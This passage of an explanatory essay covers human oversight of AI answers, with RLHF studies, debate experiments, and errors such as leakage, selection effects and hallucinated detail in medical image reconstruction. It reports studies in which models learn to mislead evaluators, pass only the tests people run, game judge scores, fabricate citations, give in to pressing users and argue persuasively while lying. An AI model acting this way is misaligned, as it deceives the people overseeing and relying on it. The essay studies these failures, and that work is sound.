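Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. If it had helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, their confidence in the wrong ones should have fallen on average. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias was the cause, and that participants may have become surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any claim in the explanation. For example, an explanation might accurately describe a real legal rule but apply it to a case it does not cover. Someone who looks up the rule and finds that it exists may then trust the wrong conclusion more. The pattern also appeared among the 39 participants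 who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

The study is less informative about whether better research guidance would help. Experts thought only about 40% of the items on GPT-4's lists were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Seeing the answer first may also have done some harm. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the answers, though two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to settle the question, but the two high scores show that a non-specialist could find most of the answers online.

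### Training on human approval

People's judgments of AI output also shape later models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If the raters cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, both receive the same reward. A convincing wrong answer can even score higher than a right one that looks doubtful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests add to the problem because their scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

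*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to spot. Evaluators judged outputs from two small language models before and after RLHF, without being told which version produced each output. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could consult the passage, and they saw the model's choice and its argument. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

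Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Their false acceptance rate rose sharply in all three versions of the experiment.

| Task | Source of the reward in training | False acceptance rate before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Reward model trained on judgments of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
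| Questions about a passage | Reward model trained on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so carelessness does not explain the change. Those programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a student wrote. This is partly because Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, having found in a pilot that evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The model got better at passing the kind of test people would run but did not get better at the task.

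The result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and described serious flaws. During training on the passage questions, the model received only the beginning of each passage, and in about 87% of cases this was too little to determine the answer. The reward model received none of the passage. Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. They did this for only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluation.

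The flaws make the original experiment more relevant to problems that nobody can solve. Usually neither the model nor the source of its reward could identify the right answer, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. A developer would create much the same conditions by rewarding a network when scholars found its translations of an undeciphered script persuasive.

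Newer work supports parts of this account. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers rose at first and then fell. The researchers could see the fall because they had the correct answers, whereas a developer without them would have seen only the rising scores.

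Invented citations may be another product of such rewards. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to models at different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply increased the number of fabricated ones in models that had been through the later stages, which include training on preferences, but not in the three original models, which had been trained only to predict text. A scoring program that looked only at surface features of the citations scored the later models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because it contained more citations. Naboulsi concludes that the reward may be the cause, but that this is unproven. A model that has learned to follow instructions might supply citations on request even if it knows no real ones.

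People's approval of an answer can also depend on its manner. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model under different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the model was right 82% of the time if told to put accuracy before agreement and 60% of the time without that instruction. Yet people who used the more accurate version found it less respectful and less satisfying. They were discussing policy questions or getting feedback on emails, so their ratings do not show that they preferred false answers. But a developer who trained on those ratings would favour the less reliable version.

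### The case for debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate to help a judge who cannot solve the problem. Two copies of a model defend different answers and try to expose flaws in each other's case. The judge then picks a winner, which receives the reward in training. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that honesty would become the best way to win.

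A judge may be able to settle a debate without understanding the whole problem. Suppose a model offers a 50-step calculation that the judge could not have produced. An opponent can point to step 31 and say that it divides by zero. The judge then has to check only that step. This method fails if the flaw is spread across many steps, or if the judge cannot follow the disputed step.

One-sided advice has no such safeguard. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories, with permission to lie. The models could shift belief substantially in both directions, and people who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than people who heard the case against one. The truth had some advantage, since arguments against conspiracies produced more of the very large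 changes of mind, and later corrections reversed the effect of arguments for them.

### Experiments with debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments on debate, which gave mixed results. Debate beat one-sided advice when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, but it did not consistently help otherwise. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from showing the judge the relevant passages.

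Carro and colleagues recruited people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Around half started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each person chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of a strong model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was right half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker models acting as judges did not improve comparably in most settings, and some did worse.

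These are real improvements, but they started from a low base, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debates were also short, with three turns of at most 100 words for each side. Judges were right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool of judgments made after debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only about a quarter of the judgments reached that level.

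Debaters can also win by rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to influence how readers judged the rest. They did not change the evidence in the story. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

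Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so clumsier rhetoric would probably have had less effect. But training would select for effective rhetoric in much the same way. The experiment does not show how much the effects would cancel out if both sides used these techniques.

The mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues shows both the promise of debate and this weakness. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and it stayed near its peak for much longer. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%. However, the critic had to keep to a limit of at most 150 words. In early runs without one, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length.

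### Beating simple deference

An oversight method is worth using only if it gives more accurate results than accepting whatever the model says. Many studies of debate use an easier comparison, in which an adviser argues for the right answer only half the time. Accepting that adviser's answer gives 50% accuracy, however good the model's own answers are. In the fairer comparison, called open consultancy, the model argues for its own answer.

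The condition for beating deference is simple when there are two possible answers, because rejecting a wrong one leaves the right one. As before, let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *s* the share of right answers the judge accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate. The judge is right in *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) of cases, and deference is right in *p* of them. The judge does better when

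(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) > *p*(1 − *s*)

Accepting every answer in Study 1 would have scored 75%, and a judge can beat that only by rejecting more wrong answers than right ones. Participants caught 72 of the model's 192 errors, but their overall score of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers.

The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. If a model is right 75% of the time, the judge must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 95% of the time, the judge must be more than 19 times as likely.

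In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which people judging a leading model had beaten open consultancy. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues is not an example either. Two of the weaker models they tested as judges chose the right claim about 85% of the time before reading any debate. People chose it 57.6% of the time after a debate between stronger models, and would have done far better by asking one of those two weaker models.

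Debate has passed a version of the test in which the judge is also a model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and cut the judge's false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and all the problems had answers that a program could check.

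On a problem that nobody has solved, an evaluator may easily do better than deferring to the network. If only 5% of striking claims are true, as in the earlier example, even a poor judge can be right more often than someone who accepts them all. Rejecting them all would be right 95% of the time but would never yield a discovery, and rejecting a wrong translation of a lost script does not reveal the right one.

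Recchia and colleagues recommend testing whether a method keeps working as problems get harder. This matters because researchers can test judges only on problems with known answers. If accuracy falls steadily as questions move further beyond what the judges know, there is little reason to expect the method to work on problems whose answers nobody knows.

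## Why welcome results get less scrutiny

A researcher who cannot check a network's answer directly can still look for mistakes in the data, the code and the comparisons behind it. People tend to look harder when a result disappoints them than when it pleases them. Errors that make a result look better than it is are therefore more likely to go unnoticed, even when researchers are honest.

### How the asymmetry works

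Suppose a team trains a network to predict which patients will respond to a drug, and the first version does no better than guessing. The team hoped for more, so someone goes through the code, finds two swapped columns and fixes them. The score is still poor, so they try several other ways of preparing the data. Eventually the score jumps to 92%, and they write the paper.

Each step is reasonable, but the team stopped looking for mistakes because the score was good. When a mistake lowers the score, the team searches for the cause and will probably find it, but it stops searching when a mistake raises the score.

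Suppose 100 teams have networks that would all score 70% if nobody made a mistake. Twenty teams make a mistake that lowers their score by 10 points, twenty make one that raises it by 10, and sixty make none. The average reported score is still 70%, because the mistakes cancel out. If every team that scored 60% then finds and fixes its mistake, and no other team checks, the average rises to 72% and all the remaining mistakes are ones that raise scores. If a journal publishes only the scores of 80%, every score it publishes will be 10 points too high.

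Repeated attempts make this worse. If each revision of the code has a 5% chance of introducing a mistake that inflates the score, a team that makes 20 revisions has a 64% chance of introducing at least one. If the outcome is truly unpredictable, a team that keeps revising until it gets a good score will get it only through a mistake or luck.

### Evidence that people do this

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published three experiments under the title *Motivated Skepticism*. In two of them, participants took what they believed was a medical test. Those who got an unfavourable result took longer to decide that the test was complete and were more likely to test again. They also rated the test less accurate and thought of more unusual things in their recent lives that might have affected the result. In the other experiment, participants judged which of two students was more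 intelligent, expecting to work with the one they chose. They needed less information to judge a dislikeable student the less intelligent of the two than to judge him the more intelligent.

Some of this doubt may have been reasonable. Most people have good grounds for thinking they are healthy, so a diagnosis of illness is more likely to be wrong than a reassuring result. A researcher with strong evidence that a method works can also be right to suspect a bug when it fails. By the same reasoning, a surprisingly good score should prompt a search for errors too.

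In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that overoptimistic machine-learning researchers often question poor scores more than good ones. These researchers respond to a poor score by assuming they made a mistake and adjusting the model, when the outcome may simply be hard to predict. They tend to believe a good score, and if it is even better than they expected, they conclude that the model has found patterns no human could have seen. Kapoor and Narayanan base this observation on years of reviewing other people's work and did not measure how often it happens. It suggests that expectations alone cannot explain the asymmetry, because these researchers accept good scores that they did not expect.

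### Choosing the best of many models

A result can be inflated even if nobody makes a mistake. Researchers usually train many versions of a model and report the best one. Each version's test score depends partly on its quality and partly on luck, because a different set of test cases would have given a slightly different score. Picking the highest score favours the versions that were lucky.

Suppose 100 models are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise that follows a bell curve. On average, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of the noise's typical size) above the models' true accuracy. If each model is right 70% of the time and is tested on 400 cases, one standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. The best score will therefore average about 76%, even though every model's true accuracy is 70%.

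| Number of equally good models | Expected lead of the best score, in standard deviations | Expected best score when the true level is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 73.5% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 77.4% |

These figures assume that each model's luck is independent. Models tested on the same cases share some luck, since an easy set of cases helps them all, and this reduces the winner's lead. If the correlation between their scores is *r*, the lead is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it.

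Models usually differ in quality too. If their true quality varies as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead is real. Choosing the top-scoring model is then sensible, but its score is still too high. Researchers can correct this by testing the winner on cases that played no part in choosing it. A reader who sees only the published score cannot correct it, because researchers seldom report how many versions they tried. The published score is also too high if 100 teams try one model each and only the most successful team publishes.

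### Data leakage

Researchers usually guard against a misleadingly high score by keeping some cases out of training and testing the model on them. Data leakage undermines this protection by giving the model information, in training or testing, that it would not have in real use, which inflates its score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) describe eight ways this can happen in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*.

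| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Researchers test the model on the cases it trained on |
| Preparing all the data together | They fill in missing values using training and test cases at once |
| Choosing inputs on all the data | They keep the inputs that best predict the outcome, test cases included |
| Duplicates | The same case appears in both sets |
| An illegitimate input | The model predicts high blood pressure from the use of blood-pressure drugs |
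| Using the future | The test set contains events from before the training data |
| Related cases | Images of one patient's tissue appear in both sets |
| An unrepresentative test set | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are the hardest to diagnose |

Leakage can produce an excellent score from uninformative data. In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman describe a simulation with 50 cases and 5,000 random inputs unrelated to the outcome. They used all the cases to pick the 100 inputs that happened to match the outcome best, then repeatedly trained a simple model on some cases and tested it on the rest. Its error rate averaged 3%, although no model could do better than 50% on new cases. Because they had already used the test cases to choose the inputs, holding those cases back during training did not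 make the test independent.

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews in which researchers had checked machine-learning studies in their own field for errors. They found 22, which covered 17 fields and reported leakage in 294 papers. They consider this a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same errors and most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. The count does not show what share of machine-learning research is affected, since nobody chose the fields or papers at random.

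By its last update in May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews in 30 fields, covering 648 affected papers. The rates vary widely. A review of attempts to predict court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers, while one in brain imaging found them in 18 of 122. According to the list, such problems mean that the evidence for a claim falls short of the accepted standard, but they do not prove the claim wrong. Narayanan admits to several such problems in his own work.

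Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One paper had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, which could leak information between them. Two others reused its completed dataset. The fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four papers.

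Readers could have found these errors only by checking the data and code, which researchers often fail to provide. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* cites a survey of 1,800 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request. In 93% of cases, they did not. It also describes complaints from researchers who cannot publish sound work because their scores fall below the inflated ones already in print. An error that inflates a score can thus set the standard that later results have to beat, which gives other teams a reason to keep adjusting their models.

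### The cancer microbiome study

In 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that traces of microbial DNA could reveal what type of cancer a patient had. They searched for non-human DNA in genetic sequences from more than 10,000 patients with 33 types of cancer. Machine-learning models trained on the results could tell many of the cancers apart almost perfectly. If this had been right, a blood test might have detected cancer from the microbes associated with it.

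Abraham Gihawi, Steven Salzberg and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2023 and described two basic errors. The original team had identified microbes by comparing each piece of DNA with a database of known genomes. Some of the bacterial genomes in that database contained stretches of human DNA, so the software labelled millions of human sequences as bacterial.

The other error arose when the team adjusted the counts to remove differences between the laboratories that had processed the samples. The adjustment gave different values to different cancers even for microbes that had not appeared in the samples. This created an artificial signature for each type of cancer, which the models learned to recognize. The samples held back for testing had gone through the same adjustment, so they carried the same signatures and the models passed the test.

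One visible warning sign was that the models relied partly on a virus known from shrimp to recognise a cancer of the adrenal gland. A researcher would probably have taken this as evidence of a bug if the models had scored poorly, but their near-perfect scores made it easier to suppose that they had found something unexpected.

The original team maintained that their main conclusions held when they changed the methods. *Nature* published a retraction in June 2024. By then, according to Gihawi and colleagues, more than a dozen other published studies had used the same flawed data. In a later analysis, Salzberg's group searched 5,734 whole-genome datasets from 25 types of cancer. They found far fewer microbes than the earlier work had reported, and many of those they found were known contaminants. This removes the evidence that nearly every type of cancer has its own recognisable mixture of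 microbes. Microbes may still play a role in cancer, and the link is well established for some, such as the papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer.

### The aftershock network

A correct score can also mislead if researchers compare it with the score of a poor baseline, the existing or simpler method against which they judge a new one. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries, Brendan Meade and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* on a neural network that predicted where aftershocks would occur, based on how a large earthquake had changed the stresses in the surrounding rock.

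The team measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen place that had aftershocks than to a randomly chosen place that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network reached about 0.85, while the baseline, a traditional measure of stress change, reached 0.58.

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, doubted the result and spent months re-examining it. *Stand Up for Best Practices* (Shah, 2019) reports leakage between the training and test data, and a test score well above the training score. Models usually do slightly worse on new cases than on those they trained on, so a higher test score is a warning sign, though it could also occur because the test earthquakes were easier. Shah sent the analysis to *Nature*, which replied in January 2019 that it saw no need for a correction because the researchers were mainly concerned with learning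 about the natural world and "not with details of the algorithm design". That defence is weak, since the network's score was the main reason to think it had learned anything about the natural world.

Later in 2019, *Nature* published a critique by Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo. They matched the network's AUC using a logistic regression with two free parameters, compared with the network's 13,451. Their model used only a place's distance from the fault and how far the fault had slipped. Aftershocks are more likely close to a fault that has slipped a lot, and the network's score gave no evidence that it had learned much more than that.

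The comparison undermines the inference that the network's large improvement over the baseline reflected a discovery about earthquakes, though it does not show that the network was wrong about where aftershocks occur. A good baseline would have exposed the problem before publication, but a team whose network has just beaten the field's usual method by a wide margin has little incentive to try a simpler one.

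The problem reappeared in newer earthquake forecasting. In 2024 Samuel Stockman, Daniel Lawson and Maximilian Werner pointed out that a dataset commonly used to test neural forecasts had an improper split between training and test data, and that researchers had not compared the networks with the model seismologists normally use. When the three made that comparison on better datasets, none of the five neural models they tested beat the older model.

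### Weak baselines in equation solving

Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim looked for the same weakness in research that aims to solve the equations of fluid motion faster with neural networks than with conventional numerical methods. In a 2024 review, they found 76 papers claiming that a network outperformed a standard method on such an equation. They judged that 60 of these papers (79%) used a weak baseline.

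McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules for comparing a neural network fairly with a conventional method. The two should be equally accurate or take equally long, and the conventional method should be an efficient one for the problem. Breaking the first rule can make a network look much faster than it is. Suppose a conventional program takes 100 seconds to simulate a two-dimensional flow on a fine grid, and a network produces a rougher answer in 0.1 seconds. The network seems 1,000 times faster. But if a rough answer is good enough, the program can use a grid eight times coarser in each direction and time steps eight times longer. That is 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times less work, so it finishes in about 0.2 seconds. If its answer is then as accurate as the network's, the network is only about twice as fast.

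The review also found signs that researchers underreport negative results. Together with weak baselines, this makes the published record too optimistic, because successes look larger than they are and some failures go unreported. Judging whether a baseline is weak takes some discretion, so other reviewers might get a figure somewhat different from 79%. A paper with a weak baseline has not shown that its network is better than what was already available, though the network may still be useful.

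### Three claims about an enzyme system

In all these cases, researchers eventually found a specific error or a better comparison. A welcome result can also mislead by combining claims that need different checks. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its AI model Claude had found the system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. The announcement implied that a pattern exists, that it is new and that it might matter, and the evidence for these three claims differs greatly.

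The evidence that the pattern exists is strong. The pattern consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a partner gene and a long series of DNA repeats beside it. In the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe repeating units of about 200 DNA letters. Anyone with the sequences can look for and count the repeats. The company's scientists found in laboratory tests that the cell reads the repeats out as distinct short RNAs, according to Constantin (2026) in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. In published data from another phage infection, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA after 15 minutes.

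Biologists disputed whether the pattern was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known of the repeats for more than a year without publishing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which relays his comments from the New York Times, also quotes the bioengineer Seth Shipman: "Many of us know about these systems." If they are right, the finding is less novel than claimed, but there is more reason to believe the pattern exists.

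Mestre's team had shared unpublished information with Claude, and he worried that Anthropic had used such information to train later models. That would have been a form of leakage, because the model would have had a hint about the answer it was supposed to find on its own. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

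Both sides could be right about novelty, because Anthropic's reply concerns published work, while Mestre and Shipman were talking about what specialists already knew. *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed* (Manney, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but said Claude "appears to be the first to notice" the system's defining features. Mestre's account contradicts that wording. The AI agent searched the literature before filing its report, but such a search cannot find what other laboratories have not published, so nobody knows how often it wrongly accepts a finding as new.

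No public evidence settles the question about training. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude noticed the repeats while reading the DNA directly, and they link this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA in general. This supports the company's account, because Claude could have found the pattern this way without having learned of it from anyone. But something in training may still have made the model more likely to look there, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to find out.

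The evidence that the system matters is the weakest. Anthropic said it did not know what the system does. According to Constantin, the technical report adds that the scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it affects the RNAs from the repeats. The main reason to think the system is important is that only a handful of known systems share this set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a reasonable basis for further experiments. But biologists have learned most about the systems that turned out to be useful, so the known examples may make the unknown ones look more promising than they are.

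Selection also makes the resemblance to CRISPR less impressive. Constantin reports that the agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. A search that large is likely to turn up something that looks like a famous system. The repeats are just as real, but they are weaker evidence of an important function than if someone had examined a single enzyme and found them.

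Outside experts mostly made the same distinction. According to Bot Mutiny, Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, reviewed the technical report, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and thought it deserved further investigation. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, mentions a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

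Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, presents the work as a major advance because the AI made the discovery mostly on its own, while noting that any use in biology remains unclear. This claim about AI would need its own evidence, such as how often reports from similar searches prove correct. Bot Mutiny notes that the initial search ran without human intervention, but that Anthropic's scientists directed the later analysis.

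### Blind analysis

Physicists use blind analysis to scrutinise welcome and unwelcome results equally. They make their analysis choices and look for errors before they see the result, so they cannot tell whether a correction will bring it closer to what they hope for.

In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman illustrated the problem with measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's early value was slightly too low, and later values rose to the correct one gradually rather than all at once. According to Feynman, this happened because physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, but looked less hard when their number was close to his.

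One common technique is a hidden offset. Suppose theory predicts that a quantity equals 100, and a team's data give 104. A computer adds a secret number, say −7.3, so the team sees only 96.7. The team then finds a calibration error, and correcting it raises the result by 1.5. Without the offset, they would have seen the result move from 104 to 105.5, further from the prediction, and might have found reasons to reject the correction. With the offset, they see 96.7 become 98.2 and can't tell whether the result has moved toward the prediction or away from it, so they have to judge the correction on its merits. After finishing every check, they remove the offset and report 105.5, whatever they think of it.

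The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, measured how quickly muons, heavier relatives of the electron, wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team built an offset into the equipment by setting the experiment's clock to a secret frequency, so nobody analysing the data could convert the measurements into a final value. The team learned the frequency in February 2021, after agreeing that the analysis was complete.

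Researchers can do something similar with neural networks by having someone else keep the answers to the test cases. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an impartial organiser holds the test data in modelling competitions, whereas in most scientific work the researchers have the whole dataset while they build the model. In a blind test, a team would have to choose one model, one baseline and one measure of success, and then get a single score. If the team could submit 100 models and keep the best, the selection effect would return.

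Blinding stops people's hopes from influencing their choices in an analysis, but it does not remove errors that don't depend on those hopes. In 2011 the OPERA experiment in Italy used a blind analysis and still reported neutrinos that seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The main cause was a badly connected optical fibre in the timing system, which delayed a signal whether or not anyone knew the result.

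Blinding or an analysis plan fixed in advance would not have prevented several of the errors in this section. Blinding the cancer researchers to their models' scores would not have removed human DNA from the database of bacterial genomes. A team can also choose a weak baseline in good faith before seeing any results, and following the plan exactly would not correct it. Catching such errors takes other tests, including negative controls, in which researchers run the whole method on data that contain no real signal.

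Kapoor and Narayanan propose a complementary remedy, a form with 21 questions on which researchers explain why each type of leakage is absent. If researchers filled it in for every model, whatever the score, they would be less likely to look for errors only when a result disappointed them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that researchers could still give false answers, and that others can verify the answers only if they can rerun the analysis.

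Blinding is also harder when the result is not a number. Someone translating an undeciphered script cannot add a secret offset to the meaning of a sentence, and will notice if a text starts to read like a royal decree. But they can fix the value of every sign and the rules of grammar before seeing a new inscription, then publish whatever those rules produce, even if it is nonsense.

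## How networks fill in what the data do not show

Even a blind analysis can produce a false picture if the measurements don't contain enough information to determine the true one. Researchers face this problem when they reconstruct images from fast medical scans, brain activity or radio waves emitted near a black hole. A neural network fills the gaps with detail typical of its training images, which can look as sharp as detail from the data.

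### Many images, one measurement

Suppose *x* is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses. An instrument turns it into a measurement

*y* = *Ax* + noise

where *A* describes how the instrument combines the pixels. Reconstruction means working back from *y* to *x*.

If an image has only two pixels and an instrument measures only their sum, a reading of 10 fits the images (5, 5), (9, 1) and (1, 9). A network trained on images with bright left sides will return something like (9, 1). Checking this answer against the measurement gives a residual of zero, because 9 + 1 = 10, but the mirror image, (1, 9), would also give zero.

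The null space of *A* is the set of changes to the image that leave the measurement the same. Here it consists of every change that brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount. If *v* is in the null space, then *Av* = 0 and *A*(*x* + *v*) = *Ax*. An image with the detail *v* therefore fits the measurement exactly as well as the image without it, so agreement with the measurement cannot confirm the detail. If the measurement is noisy, the same applies in practice to any detail whose effect on *y* is smaller than the noise.

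The network's answer, (9, 1), is the sum of (5, 5), which the measurement determined, and (4, −4), which the training images supplied. The finished picture shows only the sum, so a viewer cannot tell how much of it came from the instrument.

Filling in can be useful. If nearly all the images that matter are bright on the left, (9, 1) is a better guess than (5, 5). Every reconstruction method needs an assumption to choose among the images that fit the data. Older methods might assume that an image has few sharp edges. A network's assumptions come from its training images, which makes them harder to state and check.

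### False detail in medical scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies, which range from broad areas of light and dark to fine ripples. A computer then calculates the image from them. Measuring every frequency takes a long time, so an accelerated scan skips most of them, and a network can supply what is missing.

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines hallucination in reconstructed images as meaningful-looking content that the reconstruction adds or greatly amplifies and that is not faithful to the true image. This definition excludes ordinary blur. Some hallucinations look odd enough to spot, but others look plausible, and people can detect them only by comparing the reconstruction with the true image.

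The organisers of the 2020 fastMRI challenge removed most of the data from complete brain scans and asked teams to reconstruct the images, so that the results could be compared with the complete scans. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider et al., 2020) describes 19 entries from eight groups. In each of the three parts of the contest, the organisers chose three finalists by scoring how similar their images were to the complete scans. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists' images of 18 cases by how well they showed signs of disease.

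Some of the finalists' images contained features that the patient did not have. One showed a false blood vessel, possibly because of surgical staples, and another showed a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. Networks also made abnormalities look like normal anatomy. This may be the more dangerous error, because a radiologist who sees normal anatomy has little reason to order another scan.

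The images with false features still had high similarity scores, because the score is an average over the whole image. A false vessel of 60 pixels covers only about 0.06% of a 320-by-320-pixel image. The score was useful for comparing overall quality, since the radiologists preferred the highest-scoring image in 16 of the 18 cases.

The radiologists noticed false features and marked images down for them. The published examples of such features came from teams that finished second or third. But the radiologists had the complete scan beside each reconstruction, which a hospital using accelerated scans would not have. The challenge therefore doesn't show how often they would have accepted a false feature without the complete scan.

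*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes newer evidence from a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial network for accelerated MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. In two patients, artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for signs of disease, but other scans showed no lesions there. The study compared accelerated scans that used the network with standard scans that did not, so the faster scanning may have caused some of the artefacts. Many of the artefacts may also have looked nothing like real anatomy.

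Networks can also add false detail when the data contain enough information to avoid it. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks by searching for the tiny changes to an image that would most alter its reconstruction. With one network, Deep MRI, a change too small to see produced a false structure that a doctor would find hard to dismiss. An older reconstruction method was unaffected by the altered data, so missing information cannot explain the failure.

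Antun and colleagues also added playing-card symbols and letters to images to see whether small details would survive. A network trained only on pictures of ellipses lost all of them. Deep MRI preserved them, although its training images contained nothing similar, so a network that does well on one of these tests can fail the other. Three of the six networks produced worse images when given more data than they had trained with. The tiny changes were worst cases found by a computer search, and ordinary scanner noise may rarely resemble them. Antun and colleagues accept that large trials might show that such failures are rare.

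### How much false detail is unavoidable

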